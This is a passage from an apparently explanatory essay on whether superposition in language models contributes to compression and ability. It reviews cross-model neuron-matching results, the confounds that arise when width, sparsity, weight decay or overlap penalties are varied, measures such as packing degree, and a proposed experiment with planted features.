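Comparing models of different sizes has similar limits. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran about 10 million tokens through models from four families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They looked for pairs of neurons in different models that were each other's closest match. The number of these shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. The models had between 40,000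 and 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold range. With an exponent of 0.6, a fiftyfold increase in neurons gives about ten times as many shared ones, so shared neurons fall to about a fifth of their original fraction of the total.

Dravid and colleagues report that shared neurons responded more selectively in larger models, while the growing remainder stayed less selective. Larger models also compress text better, which could mean that superposition contributes to compression, or equally that models compress better because more of their neurons have become selective. Larger models differ in width, depth and other ways, and the researchers didn't vary any of these separately. Matching neurons across models may also favour selective ones, because two models are unlikely to mix unrelated features in the same way. The researchers' explanation of the trend assumes that models of every size represent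 more features than they have neurons, so the trend can't be used to show that they do.

### Changing superposition alone

A decisive experiment would train several language models with different amounts of superposition but the same text, computing power and number of parameters. Researchers would then measure the models' bits per character on text written after the training data, and their scores on tasks not used in training. Such an experiment is difficult because the obvious ways of changing superposition also change something else.

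Doubling a model's width at the same depth roughly quadruples the number of weights. Researchers could keep that number the same by removing layers or setting three quarters of the weights to zero, but a shallower model computes in fewer steps, and a sparser one may be harder to train. Guo and colleagues found that width also affects how many features a network represents.

Sparsity is a property of the data, so changing it changes what the network has to compress. Suppose a layer has 10,000 independent yes-or-no features. Their entropy is about 454 bits per input if 50 are active on average, and about 808 bits if 100 are. A network trained on the denser data would have a higher loss for reasons unrelated to how it arranges its features.

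Weight decay doesn't change the width or the data, and Liu and colleagues used it successfully in their toy model. It is less specific in language models, because it acts on every weight and can change how much a model gains from fine-tuning. Researchers could also penalise overlap directly by adding a loss term that grows when feature directions or rows of weights point the same way. Any such penalty pulls training away from predicting the next token, so it could raise the loss whether or not superposition matters. A fair comparison would include a model with an equally strong penalty on something irrelevant, such as overlap with fixed random directions. The case for a causal effect would be much stronger if weight decay, an overlap penalty and split neurons all changed superposition by the same amount, and bits per character changed by the same amount each time.

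Superposition involves both the number of features a network represents and the interference between them, and the two are hard to separate. At a fixed width, a network can reduce overlap by representing fewer features or by arranging the same features better. The link is about the number of features, while Kong and colleagues mainly changed the interference. An experiment to test the link would have to measure both.

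Shi and colleagues define two suitable measures. The *packing degree* is the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover to within a stated error. In the earlier example of French and dogs, a ReLU decoder can recover both features from one neuron, so the packing degree is 2. The *superposition benefit* compares a network's reconstruction error with that of the best arrangement of the same width without overlaps. Researchers can calculate these measures only if they know the features, and they don't know them in a language model.

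Researchers usually count the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead, but the count depends on the size of the dictionary. In Sarkar and Deka's middle layer, 87 percent of the available latents were in use, so a larger dictionary might well have found more. The number of active latents is also unreliable. For an earlier layer of the same model, the paper gives about 7,400 in the text and 235 in a table. The reported critical width of 1,147 is based on the second figure, and the first would give about 10,600.

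A change to the model can also change how well the autoencoder works. If a penalty on overlap makes activation vectors easier to reconstruct, the autoencoder may need fewer latents even though the model represents as many features as before. Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition and ways to control whether it occurs among their open questions.

Researchers could get around the problem by planting features. They could mix into the training text a large artificial vocabulary whose words have known properties, each relevant to predicting what follows. They could then count how many of these properties a fixed type of decoder recovers from each layer, and vary how rare the properties are without changing the rest of the text. This would measure superposition only for the planted features, but researchers could compare all the models on the same features.

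The experiment would also have to detect small differences. On Liu and Gore's account, doubling the width of a well-balanced model could save about 0.14 bits per token by reducing interference, or about 0.035 bits per character at four characters per token. Judging by Falcon 7B and Llama 2 70B in Huang and colleagues' results, that saving corresponds to roughly 4 points on tests of knowledge. Changing superposition at a fixed width may have a smaller effect. Researchers would therefore need to train several models at each setting, with different random starting weights, to separate the effect from chance.

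If bits per character fell and task scores rose as the packing degree increased, that would strongly support the claim that superposition contributes to both compression and ability. If bits per character fell but task scores didn't change, superposition would help with compression but not with ability. If a model with a packing degree of 1 or less did as well as the others, that would be evidence against the claim that superposition is necessary, provided the planted features were typical of the rest.

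None of the experiments described here fixes data, computing power and parameters in a language model while changing only superposition. The one by Kong and colleagues comes closest, because it fixes the number of nonzero weights and uses a control for the number of neurons. They name transformers and larger models as the next step for their method.
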